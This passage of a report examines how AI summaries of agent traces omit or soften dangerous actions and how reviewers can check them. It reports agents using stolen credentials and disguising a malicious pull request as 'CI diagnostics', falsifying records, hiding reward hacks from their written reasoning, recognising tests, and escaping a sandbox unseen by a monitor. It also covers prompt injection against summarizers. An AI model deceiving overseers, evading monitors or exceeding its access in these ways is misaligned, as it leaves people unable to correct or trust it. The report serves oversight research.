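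As described earlier, omissions are more likely when the trace is long, both when agents summarize their own work and when models read whole transcripts. In the test on whole transcripts, the dangerous actions came near the end. A model that focused mostly on the beginning and end of a transcript would do worse on actions in the middle, such as event 640, which comes about a third of the way through the release.

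### A malicious pull request labeled "diagnostics"

In the clearest case of laundering in the Hugging Face investigation, an agent used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request (a proposed code change that a project's owners can accept or reject) in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. The change was malicious, but the agent titled it "Draft: CI diagnostics" (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing that many projects run on new code). The description called it a temporary network check that nobody should merge.

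An analysis agent read the transcript and wrote an account that did not make clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call the account substantially misleading. When they asked another analysis agent to review the same behavior, it replied that the first one may have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the pull request. It added that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

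These are poor excuses. The agents were organizing the attack on the message board, so approval given there was worth nothing. An agent using stolen credentials also has little reason to think the owner has given permission.

The sweep for attempts to deceive humans did find innocuous comments on malicious pull requests, but an analysis agent's description of them did not convey the danger. Asking a second analysis agent didn't help, perhaps because it was the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not see either agent tell an outright lie, and have no specific evidence that either played the behavior down on purpose.

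A possible explanation they noticed is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the analysis agents, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading without questioning it. The format may encourage this, since a transcript includes the acting agent's reasons for almost every step but nothing from the people the agent harms.

In a less clear-cut example, one agent reasoned that a different way of loading its code would look less suspicious. An analysis agent dismissed this as not very concerning because the first agent was worried about software that rejects suspicious content, not about a person. That may well be correct, and the sweep was looking for deception of humans. But a reviewer also needs to know when an agent tries to get past a security check, and can easily mistake the dismissal for a finding that the agent did nothing dangerous.

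Even an accurate anecdote can mislead if it shows the agents at their best. One agent asked the board for consent to email a dataset's owner and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. Told alone, this story makes the agents look scrupulous. It leaves out that the email would have gone out through an account on a hacked machine, and that Wijk and colleagues think the agent that asked probably took part in the attack.

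The investigators worry that the same habit made the agents look more impressive and better organized than they were. The agents talked about owners, deadlines and vetoes, as people in a well-run company might. One agent announced a fairly high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Someone summarizing this in the agent's terms would write that the plan had passed without a veto.

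When a system summarizes in layers, one layer can make a dangerous action look harmless, and the next can then omit it. If the first layer describes the pull request as "network diagnostics", the second may leave it out as routine. The final summary then won't mention the pull request, and a check of the second layer alone would find nothing wrong.

### Text that acts as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it summarizes as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. A web page, file or message in the trace may contain text that the summarizer follows as if the operator had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it could lead the summarizer to omit a dangerous action or make it sound harmless. This could also happen without an attack, because agents routinely give one another instructions, and the summarizer could mistake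 one of these for an instruction to itself.

Wijk and colleagues report no case of this, but the conditions for it were present. They note that agents on the message board may have taken assignments from other agents as instructions, and the analysis agents read the same assignments. Many agents were also trying to fool a scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, but the investigators' model read them instead.

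### How training could teach concealment

A model can also learn to leave things out. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI models, software scores each attempt at a task and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score drops whenever a model admits to taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them. If shortcuts also help it finish tasks, it scores highest by taking them and not mentioning them.

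Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report calls these shortcuts reward hacks, meaning ways to get a good score without doing the task as intended.

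| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting words about hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the number of hacks had grown.

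In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. However, the run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a little of this kind of training can make agents more capable and better aligned. With too much of it, agents learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. According to *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, previous work found inconsistent results on whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring.

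A summarizer could come under similar pressure from its readers. Suppose a company trains one on reviewers' reactions. A warning that the reviewer confirms earns one point, and a warning that the reviewer dismisses costs c points. An omitted danger costs nothing, because nobody finds out about it. If an event has probability p of being dangerous, then

expected score for a warning = p − c(1 − p)

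A warning raises the summarizer's expected reward only if p, the probability that the event is dangerous, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a false alarm relative to the reward for a correct warning. With c = 1, the summarizer learns to mention events that are more likely than not to be dangerous. With c = 4, the threshold is 80%, so it would omit an upload with a 30% chance of containing a password, which any reviewer would want to see. Nobody at the company would have intended this, and the reviewers would notice only that false alarms had become rarer.

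The comparison with Google's run is weak in two ways. Google's model was writing about its own shortcuts, which could raise its score, while a summarizer normally gains nothing from other agents' shortcuts. Developers can also check a summary against the trace during training and penalize omissions directly, at least on short traces, but they have no record of a model's actual thinking to check its written reasoning against. However, a summary is a finished product, so developers will usually want to train the model to write better ones, whereas they can avoid training on its reasoning, as Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI tries to do.

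### The case against trusting AI summarizers

These faults suggest a general argument against using AI models to report on AI agents. Models share faults, so a summarizer may overlook what the agents overlooked. It may also be biased toward the agents or misreport their actions to protect them. Reviewers need summaries because they can't read the traces, so they can't easily check the summarizer's work. If all of this is true, a reviewer has no good reason to believe a summary that reports nothing wrong.

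The pull-request case is some evidence that summarizers share faults. Two summarizers that each miss 20% of dangerous events would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same events as the first. Using a different model for the second summarizer, ideally one from another developer, might reduce this overlap. However, about 95% of the agents in the attack were already running on a different model from the analysis agents, although OpenAI had made both. The tendency to adopt the agent's viewpoint may therefore come from something other than a model's bias toward copies of itself. The investigators did not test summarizers from other companies, so their work doesn't show how much switching developers would help.

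Deceit is harder to rule out because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, working closely with other agents on things it knew to be unwanted. Wijk and colleagues add that reading so many transcripts about collusion might have made it more likely to collude. They didn't notice any lies, and much of what it reported was damaging to the agents, including the falsified records. This is only moderately reassuring, since a model trying to deceive them could admit what was obvious and hide the rest.

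The investigators' searches also suggested that the agents had rarely thought about deceiving humans. If so, deceit in the analysis seems less likely, but GPT-5.6 Sol ran those searches too, so better evidence would have to come from a separate source. OpenAI's researchers were running their own monitors for severe deception by the agents in the attack. They told the investigators that they had found nothing notable so far but had not finished the work.

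Another possible check is to read the summarizer's reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. Taylor and colleagues count written reasoning and honesty training among five sources of evidence for overseers, and recommend that developers track and report changes that would make oversight harder.

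However, the argument holds even without deceit. The investigators found no sign that the misleading account of the pull request was intentional, but a reviewer who relied on it would have made the same mistake either way.

Checking a summary for omissions takes a long time, but checking the statements it contains takes much less. If every statement cites the events behind it, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each can check 100 statements in five hours. Reading the whole 100-agent run from the first section would take 5,000 hours. Three minutes may not be enough for messages as cryptic as those on the board, and the reviewer also has to open the right source. The pull request's title looks just as harmless in the original as in a summary, so the reviewer would have to read the code or the agent's reasoning to find the problem.

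A summary has no citation for an event it leaves out, so a reviewer can't find the omission by opening citations. Testers can estimate how often a summarizer omits dangerous actions by planting some in a trace (see "How to check a summary against the raw trace"), but a good average doesn't prove that a particular summary is complete. An AI summarizer's warnings therefore deserve more trust than its all-clears. A reviewer can often confirm a warning by opening a few events, but would have to search the rest of the trace to confirm that nothing else was wrong.

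## How to check a summary against the raw trace

A reviewer can check a summary's statements fairly quickly by looking up the events behind them, but finding everything it leaves out requires reading the whole trace. Testers therefore use random samples, planted events or a second record of the same run to estimate how much the summary omits.

### Linking each sentence to its evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that links an agent's claims to the evidence for them. (It has no connection with the ledgers in *Write Once, Check Many*.) It runs alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and works in four steps:

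1. It saves an unaltered copy of the transcript and logs when each session, request and tool call starts and stops.
2. A program sorts the transcript into standard types of record, each with a link to the original line. It lists any missing or unfamiliar lines so that they don't silently disappear.
3. An AI model groups the records into small pieces of work, such as a command and its output, and then groups those into phases, such as inspecting files or validating a result.
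4. The model connects these with labeled arrows. For example, an action "produces" a file, a later test shows that a change was "checked by" something, and a result "supports" a claim.

A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim, follow the graph's arrows back to a table or a test, and open the original record. The first two steps in building the graph follow fixed rules, but the last two depend on a model's interpretation, which Kim and colleagues warn may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. Their dashboard therefore also shows how the model built the graph, which helps a reviewer tell the agent's mistakes from mistakes in the graph.

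The evaluation consists of two Codex sessions. In one, the agent cleaned air-quality measurements and reported how pollution varies over the day. The graph connected the report to its tables and plot, and showed that the first script had failed and how the agent repaired it. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library. The agent's final status listed one passing test run, but the graph showed that one run tested the function's main behavior and a later run tested how it handled missing data.

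These examples show what the software can display, but Kim and colleagues don't report how often an arrow is correct, or whether reviewers who use the graph find more errors or work faster. They suggest rebuilding the graph of the same session several times to see whether it comes out the same.

The NetworkX example also shows why a reviewer has to read the cited event and not just confirm that it exists. The claim "All tests passed" could cite a real test run that covered only half of the software. Sometimes even reading the source doesn't settle the question. One classifier in the Hugging Face investigation reported a falsified entry that seemed to predate the message board. Wijk and colleagues think this was an error, but they could not tell whether the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event wasn't tampering at all.

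### Perfect citations and a missing leak

Suppose the summary of the software release reads, "The tester reported that all tests passed (1,850), and the publisher released the software (1,902)." Both citations are correct, so the summary scores 100% for support, even though it omits the upload that made the token public. The score would stay at 100% if the summary gained fifty more accurate sentences about the tests or was cut to a single accurate sentence.

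A graph like LEDGER's has the same limit, since no path leads from the summary to an upload that no sentence mentions.

Software can instead follow the same links in reverse and list the events that no sentence refers to. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) measured omission this way across 5,115 agent sessions. In reports on their own work, the agents referred to an average of 9.4% of their actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims.

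A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so omissions aren't a sign of dishonesty. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but that difference is too small to help a reviewer decide which reports to distrust. If a summary of the release mentioned 9.4% of its 2,000 events, the list of unmentioned events would have about 1,800 entries, and the reviewer would still need a way to find the few that matter.

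### What random checks can rule out

The simplest way to look for omissions is to pick events at random. A tester reads each one with enough of the surrounding trace to understand it, then decides whether the summary should have included it but didn't. Suppose the tester checks 300 events and finds no such omission. If a share m of all events were wrongly omitted, the chance of this result would be

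(1 − m)^300

When m is 1%, this comes to about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the summary wrongly omits fewer than about 1% of all events. For any number n of clean checks, this limit is about 3/n.

The 1% limit is a share of all events, not of the dangerous ones, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. In a trace of a million events, it allows up to 10,000 wrongful omissions. If one event in 100,000 is dangerous, the trace has ten dangerous events, and the summary could omit all of them and stay well under the limit.

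| Dangerous events | Chance that 300 random events include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |

Checking 300,000 events at one minute each would take 5,000 hours. Even then, the tester could expect to find only about three dangerous events, far too few to estimate the summary's recall.

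Testers can do much better by sampling risky kinds of event more heavily. Suppose that 10,000 of the million events are uploads, deletions or uses of credentials, and that this group includes nine of the ten dangerous events. A random sample of 3,000 events from the group has a 96% chance of including at least one dangerous event, compared with 3% for a sample of the same size from the whole trace. Because the sample covers 30% of the group, each omission found in it represents about three omissions in the group. Some checks should still go to ordinary-looking events, because sampling this way will probably miss the tenth dangerous event.

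Sampling single events also works poorly when the danger lies in a combination of events. A tester might reasonably judge event 640 harmless if the sample didn't include event 1,871. Tracing each sampled event forwards and backwards through a provenance graph would help, but each check would take much longer.

### Planting events with known answers

To measure recall, an evaluator needs a trace whose dangerous events are already known, and can get one by planting them. For the release, the evaluator could create a fake token that unlocks nothing, write the copying and the upload into a test copy of the log, and check whether the summary reports the leak. The planted events have to fit the rest of the trace. If the coder adds a token to the notes at event 640, the tester's copy of the notes at event 1,300 has to contain it too.

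If a summarizer reports 57 of 60 planted events, its estimated recall is 95%. With only 60 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%. A margin of two points either way would require about 450 planted events.

Overall recall can also hide a weakness with one kind of event. Suppose the tester plants 20 events whose danger is obvious, 20 that matter only because of a later step, and 20 that are dangerous only in combination. If all three misses are in the last group, recall for that group is 85%, with an interval from 64% to 95%. For a company worried about leaks like the one in the release, the 85% matters more than the overall recall of 95%.

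Known real events can serve the same purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one of its monitors on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how often the monitor missed cheating. AISI still treated the monitor's results as a lower limit on how much cheating had occurred.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains another example. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An AI agent had helped choose the transcripts and missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts,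 described earlier, then found all four incidents again.

Finding four out of four does not show that a search catches nearly all such incidents, because a search that catches only half would find all four 6% of the time. Earlier searches had already found these four, so they may have been easier to find than any that remain. Planting events among the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the first scan's failure, because the missing transcripts never reached the scan. A planted event tests only the stages after it enters the system, so testers should add some at the beginning, before anything selects what to read.

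### When a model suspects a test

Planted events give a fair estimate only if the summarizer treats them like real ones. A model that detects that an event was planted may report it more carefully than a real leak.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese technology news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some details. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

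A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to review transcripts from its own audits of Mythos 5.2. An AI judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behavior. METR (2026) had already raised a related concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, warning that awareness of testing might have weakened the results.

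All of these results concern models that were themselves the subject of the test. A summarizer reading about other agents might be less suspicious, or it might notice that a token looks fake. The possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose the summarizer recognizes a share q of the planted events and always reports those, while it reports the rest at the same rate r as real events. Then

measured recall = q + (1 − q) × r

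| Share recognized (q) | True recall (r) if measured recall is 95% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% |

If a summarizer can only occasionally tell planted events from real ones, the effect on its score is limited, but one that can recognize nearly all the planted events could score 95% by reporting them while missing every real one.

Testers can make it harder for the summarizer to recognize planted dangers as tests by adapting real incidents and by planting harmless events too, so that signs of editing don't give away the dangerous ones. They can also ask a second model to pick out the planted events. If it succeeds, the summarizer probably could too, although a failure wouldn't prove that the summarizer had noticed nothing. Over time, the best check is to count how many of the real dangers discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's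 complaint, had appeared in the summaries.

### Two readers and the events both missed

Testers can also estimate omissions without planting anything. Suppose two people independently read the same trace. The first finds 40 dangerous events and the second finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second reader found 24 of the first reader's 40, or 60%. If the second reader finds 60% of all dangerous events, then those 30 are 60% of the total:

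estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the readers found 46 different events (40 + 30 − 24), so about four remain that neither noticed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in a second. Chance alone makes the estimated total of about 50 events uncertain by about five either way.

The method assumes that an event found by one reader is no easier than average for the other to find, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 20 obvious dangerous events, which both readers find, and 50 subtle ones. The first reader finds 20 of the subtle events and the second finds 10, with four in common. The full lists still contain 40 and 30 events with 24 in common, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70. The readers have missed 24 events, while the estimate implies they missed only four.

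Mistaken finds have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high, because two readers seldom make the same mistake. If six of the first reader's 40 events turn out to be harmless and none of them is on the second list, removing them lowers the estimate from 50 to about 43. Somebody therefore has to check the finds before calculating the estimate.

The estimate is most useful when the lists come from different methods, such as human review and a provenance graph. If two copies of one model share blind spots, their close agreement will make the lists look nearly complete. Even when the numbers are too small for an estimate, a second reader can reveal what the first missed. METR noticed some minor misbehavior by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and concluded that there might be similar undetected behavior.

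### Tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them

When the Hugging Face investigators checked their transcripts for completeness, they used the message board as the second record.

The investigators first tried this on their second visit, with about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out pieces of files, and used the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read them to decide which concerned the attack. Fifteen did, but they could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were very clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced about 25% of those. Allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated that the true share was roughly 30%.

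| Test | Transcripts | Messages | Author found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' first attempt | About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) |
| OpenAI's search for the same 15 | About 285 | 15 about the attack | 6 (40%) |
| OpenAI's larger sample | About 285 | About 300 about the attack | About 25% |
| Investigators' final test | About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 (99%) |

Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from about 7% to 45%. But this small sample was enough to show that the investigators were probably missing most of the activity, and it led to the much larger set of transcripts they received for their last visit.

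For the final test, they drew 100 new messages and told an analysis agent to search every transcript exhaustively for the action that wrote each one, trying creative methods if it failed at first. The analysis agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent responsible, or an agent whose automatic script had posted the message, but not when it was posted.

The six messages suggest how the record was incomplete. Three appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the sending agent's transcript ended, which suggests that the transcripts stopped too early. Two came from a single agent during activity that a reset had erased, and that agent later wondered in its reasoning about messages it didn't remember sending. A separate calculation put the activity lost to resets at 3 to 4%, which fits these results.

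The investigators based their two estimates of completeness, given earlier, on the 99% and the 93%. The percentages have improved since the second visit, but the comparison is not exact because the early ones covered only messages about the attack. None of the tests sampled files, although pieces of files made up most of the entries on the board.

The investigators also checked their times against a second record by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of the actions, the agents had seen a clock, and the investigators' times were right to within seconds. Their times for the other ten were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes.

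A reviewer can apply the same idea to a summary whenever the company has another record of the run. For the release, that might be the network's list of outgoing connections. If the list shows 12 uploads, the reviewer doesn't need a sample and can check whether the summary accounts for all 12.

### Rules that copy risky actions word for word

For some kinds of action, a company can avoid the question of whether the summarizer will mention them. A simple program can copy every action of that kind from the log into the summary, whatever the AI model writes. These rules might work as follows for the release:

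| Action to copy | What would appear | What the rule could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to outside addresses, with the files they contain | Event 1,871, with the notes on the list | Data that left by a route nobody counted as an upload |
| Text that looks like a password or token | Event 640 | A secret in an unfamiliar format |
| Reads of credentials files | Event 212 | Credentials stored in an ordinary file |
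| Deletions | None | A file replaced with an empty one |

The program should mask the token so that the summary doesn't expose it to more people. Another program can count the matching actions in the log and in the summary and confirm that the counts agree. If they do, recall is 100% for actions that the log records and the rules recognize, and nobody has to trust a model's judgment.

The rules won't catch a danger that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. The Hugging Face agents' messages passed through a store of software packages, so a rule for copying messages between agents would probably have missed them. A rule can also copy a misleading description. If one had copied the title of every pull request, the reviewer would have seen "Draft: CI diagnostics", as the agent intended. Copying the changed code and the account name would have been more useful. A copied log entry will also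 be false if an agent has falsified the original.

The copied actions can also be too long to read. If the rules match 1% of the 100-agent run in the first section, the program will copy 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read. It can group similar actions, provided that it shows how many actions each group contains and links to the full list.

### Does every checker need a checker?

All of these methods rely on people or software that can make mistakes. This leads to a general objection:

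1. A reviewer shouldn't rely on a summary that nobody has checked.
2. Whoever or whatever checks it can also be wrong, so the check needs a check.
3. The same is true of every further check.
4. The reviewer therefore never reaches a summary that is safe to rely on.

The tracing test shows that this objection applies in practice. The investigators used an incomplete search to measure how incomplete their transcripts were, and OpenAI's more careful search found twice as many authors. But both searches led to the same decision, that the investigators needed more transcripts. An imperfect check is good enough if its likely errors are too small to change the decision.

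Finding who wrote a message may require searching billions of tokens, but a reviewer can confirm a match by opening one transcript at one point. One person could confirm all 93 matches in the final test in a few days at most. The seven remaining messages are harder to check, because a failed search might mean that the record is missing or that the search was poor.

The usual reply to the objection is that the chain ends when people read a random sample of the raw records. They aren't relying on a summary, and an AI model's blind spots don't affect which records they read. As with hidden alerts, this works well for common behavior. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, so five random transcripts would have had a 99% chance of including at least one attacker.

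Random sampling works less well for the falsified records, which were in about 7% of the transcripts. A sample would need about 40 transcripts for a 95% chance of including one of these. Each transcript is a million tokens long, so reading the sample would take 2,000 hours, and the reader would still have to notice a few odd commands. Random sampling fails altogether for a danger that occurs once in 100,000 events, as the table of sample sizes above shows.

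It also assumes that people can recognize danger in a raw record. Wijk and colleagues relied on analysis agents for much of the context they needed, so the human check wasn't fully independent. Testers can partly correct for this by planting events for the human readers too. If the readers notice 80% of the planted events and find eight real omissions, the best estimate is that their sample contained ten real omissions.

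Raw records may also become less informative. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts it carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. But a person who samples only the actions might have the same difficulty as the monitor.

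Written reasoning may not make up for this. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

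Planted events are a more reliable final check than human sampling, because the tester already knows the right answer and doesn't need anyone to confirm it. But a tester can plant only dangers that somebody has imagined, so these checks are weakest against dangers that are both rare and unforeseen. A random sample will probably miss them, no planted event will resemble them, and two readers may both fail to recognize them. A summary could therefore pass every check and still omit them.

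## What human reviewers do with a summary

Even a complete and accurate summary doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the reviewer may skim it or trust it for the wrong reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as approving the software release because the summary describes the upload as routine. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag, such as approving the release because the summary doesn't mention the upload.

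### Three studies of one computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with AI agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could read the agent's steps, watch its browser or take over. Person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the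 failed pizza order, according to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the cart held only two.

The second study compared three short displays of finished runs:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- The citation display gave a written answer and a brief account of the process, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- The specification listed what a correct answer required and which assumptions the agent had made.

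The full trace was always available next to the display.

| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers accepted | Average time | Visits to the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | 4 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 2 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 8 |

The specification did best, but each display came with different tasks, so some of its lead may come from easier tasks. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing how well the agent carried them out. A summary such as "Fix the tests, publish the software, upload diagnostics" can mislead reviewers in the same way.

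For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with direct links into the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
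| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the published averages. They show that participants caught errors faster with the new display, but not more often. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because of two correct answers that participants rejected when they had only the ordinary trace.

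The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, although with 12 people its size is very uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed. The researchers made these displays by hand and marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent's trace recorded it as complete, even if that was wrong. A check mark could therefore make the agent's mistake more convincing.

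### Plans, actions and logs in three layers

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for developers who need to find out why a multi-agent system failed. The top layer lists each plan the agents made, the actions in it, and whether each action finished, failed or never started. It also gives the system's reasons for changing plans. Clicking on an action opens the second layer, which briefly describes the operations behind it and their results. The third layer contains the logs.

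Twelve developers each diagnosed two failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with five agents, with 20 minutes for each run. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with a plain chronological log. Their confidence was also higher with DiLLS, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.4. DiLLS helped most in finding impractical plans and skipped actions, which are hard to notice in any single log entry.

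Nobody had a list of the true failures, so some of the extra failures reported may not have been real. Three people examined each run with each display. With DiLLS, all three reported 58% of the failures, compared with 20% for the plain log. That agreement could mean the findings were sound, or that the display had drawn everyone's attention to the same place. Part of the top layer also comes from the agents' own assessment of their progress. One participant opened the details behind a step marked as progress and found that the agents had only repeated what an earlier plan had achieved.

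The participants also knew that each run had failed. In a routine review of the release, a display that highlights failed actions would show the copied token and the public upload as completed work.

### Whether reviewers open the record

In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, only half of the participants used the original text trace. In the third study, where the new display linked directly to the trace, every participant used it at least once. But opening the trace only helps if the reviewer compares it with something.

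In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded what 20 regular users of AI agents looked at when they judged finished office tasks. In some sessions, the users had an ordinary chat window with the agent's progress and output. In others, they also had a graph of the agent's steps and could open each step to see its inputs and results. They judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph and 15 of 23 with it.

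Participants who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23. One participant who wrongly accepted a run said reviewing it was like reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

This is good evidence that checking the output alone is risky, but it doesn't prove that comparing sources improved the results, since more careful people may compare sources more often. Every run in the study also contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

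The graph was most useful when the error changed the path that information took. In one task, relevant and irrelevant news articles went to the wrong destinations. Five of six participants noticed with the graph, compared with one of six without it. In another, the agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe, and the graph hardly helped: three of six participants noticed with it and two of six without it. In the release leak, a graph could show the notes going into a public bundle, but the reviewer would have to read the notes to find the token.

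People take similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and used shortcuts such as treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct. In the release, all the tests passed, but they did not cover the token.

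*Waypoint* (2026) cites long-term evidence that people who repeatedly see pull requests written by agents approve more of them and leave fewer comments on individual lines. This could be complacency, but the agents' code may also have improved. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) leaves open whether evidence from traces changes how people review agents' code. It describes a planned study in which reviewers will see the code change alone, the raw trace, or evidence extracted from the trace.

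### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents weaken the abilities that their overseers need:

1. Reliable oversight requires attention, skepticism and skill at the underlying work.
2. People who leave the work to agents get less practice at it. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, much as analysts do with alerts.
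3. The longer people oversee agents in this way, the less able they are to do it well, or, in the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer".
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, the quick approvals of tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user is supposed to authorize. They partly agree with a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface can fully make up for exhaustion or missing skills. They answer a third objection, that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, by saying that nobody has demonstrated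 the advances this would need.

The second premise is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of automation, people's accounts of their own experience, and research on writing essays with chatbots. We can't tell from this evidence how quickly a trace reviewer would lose the ability, or how much practice would prevent the loss.

Most of the proposed remedies are easy enough to try anyway. Reviewers can record their own view before they see a recommendation, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. Managers can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers' behavior is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data.

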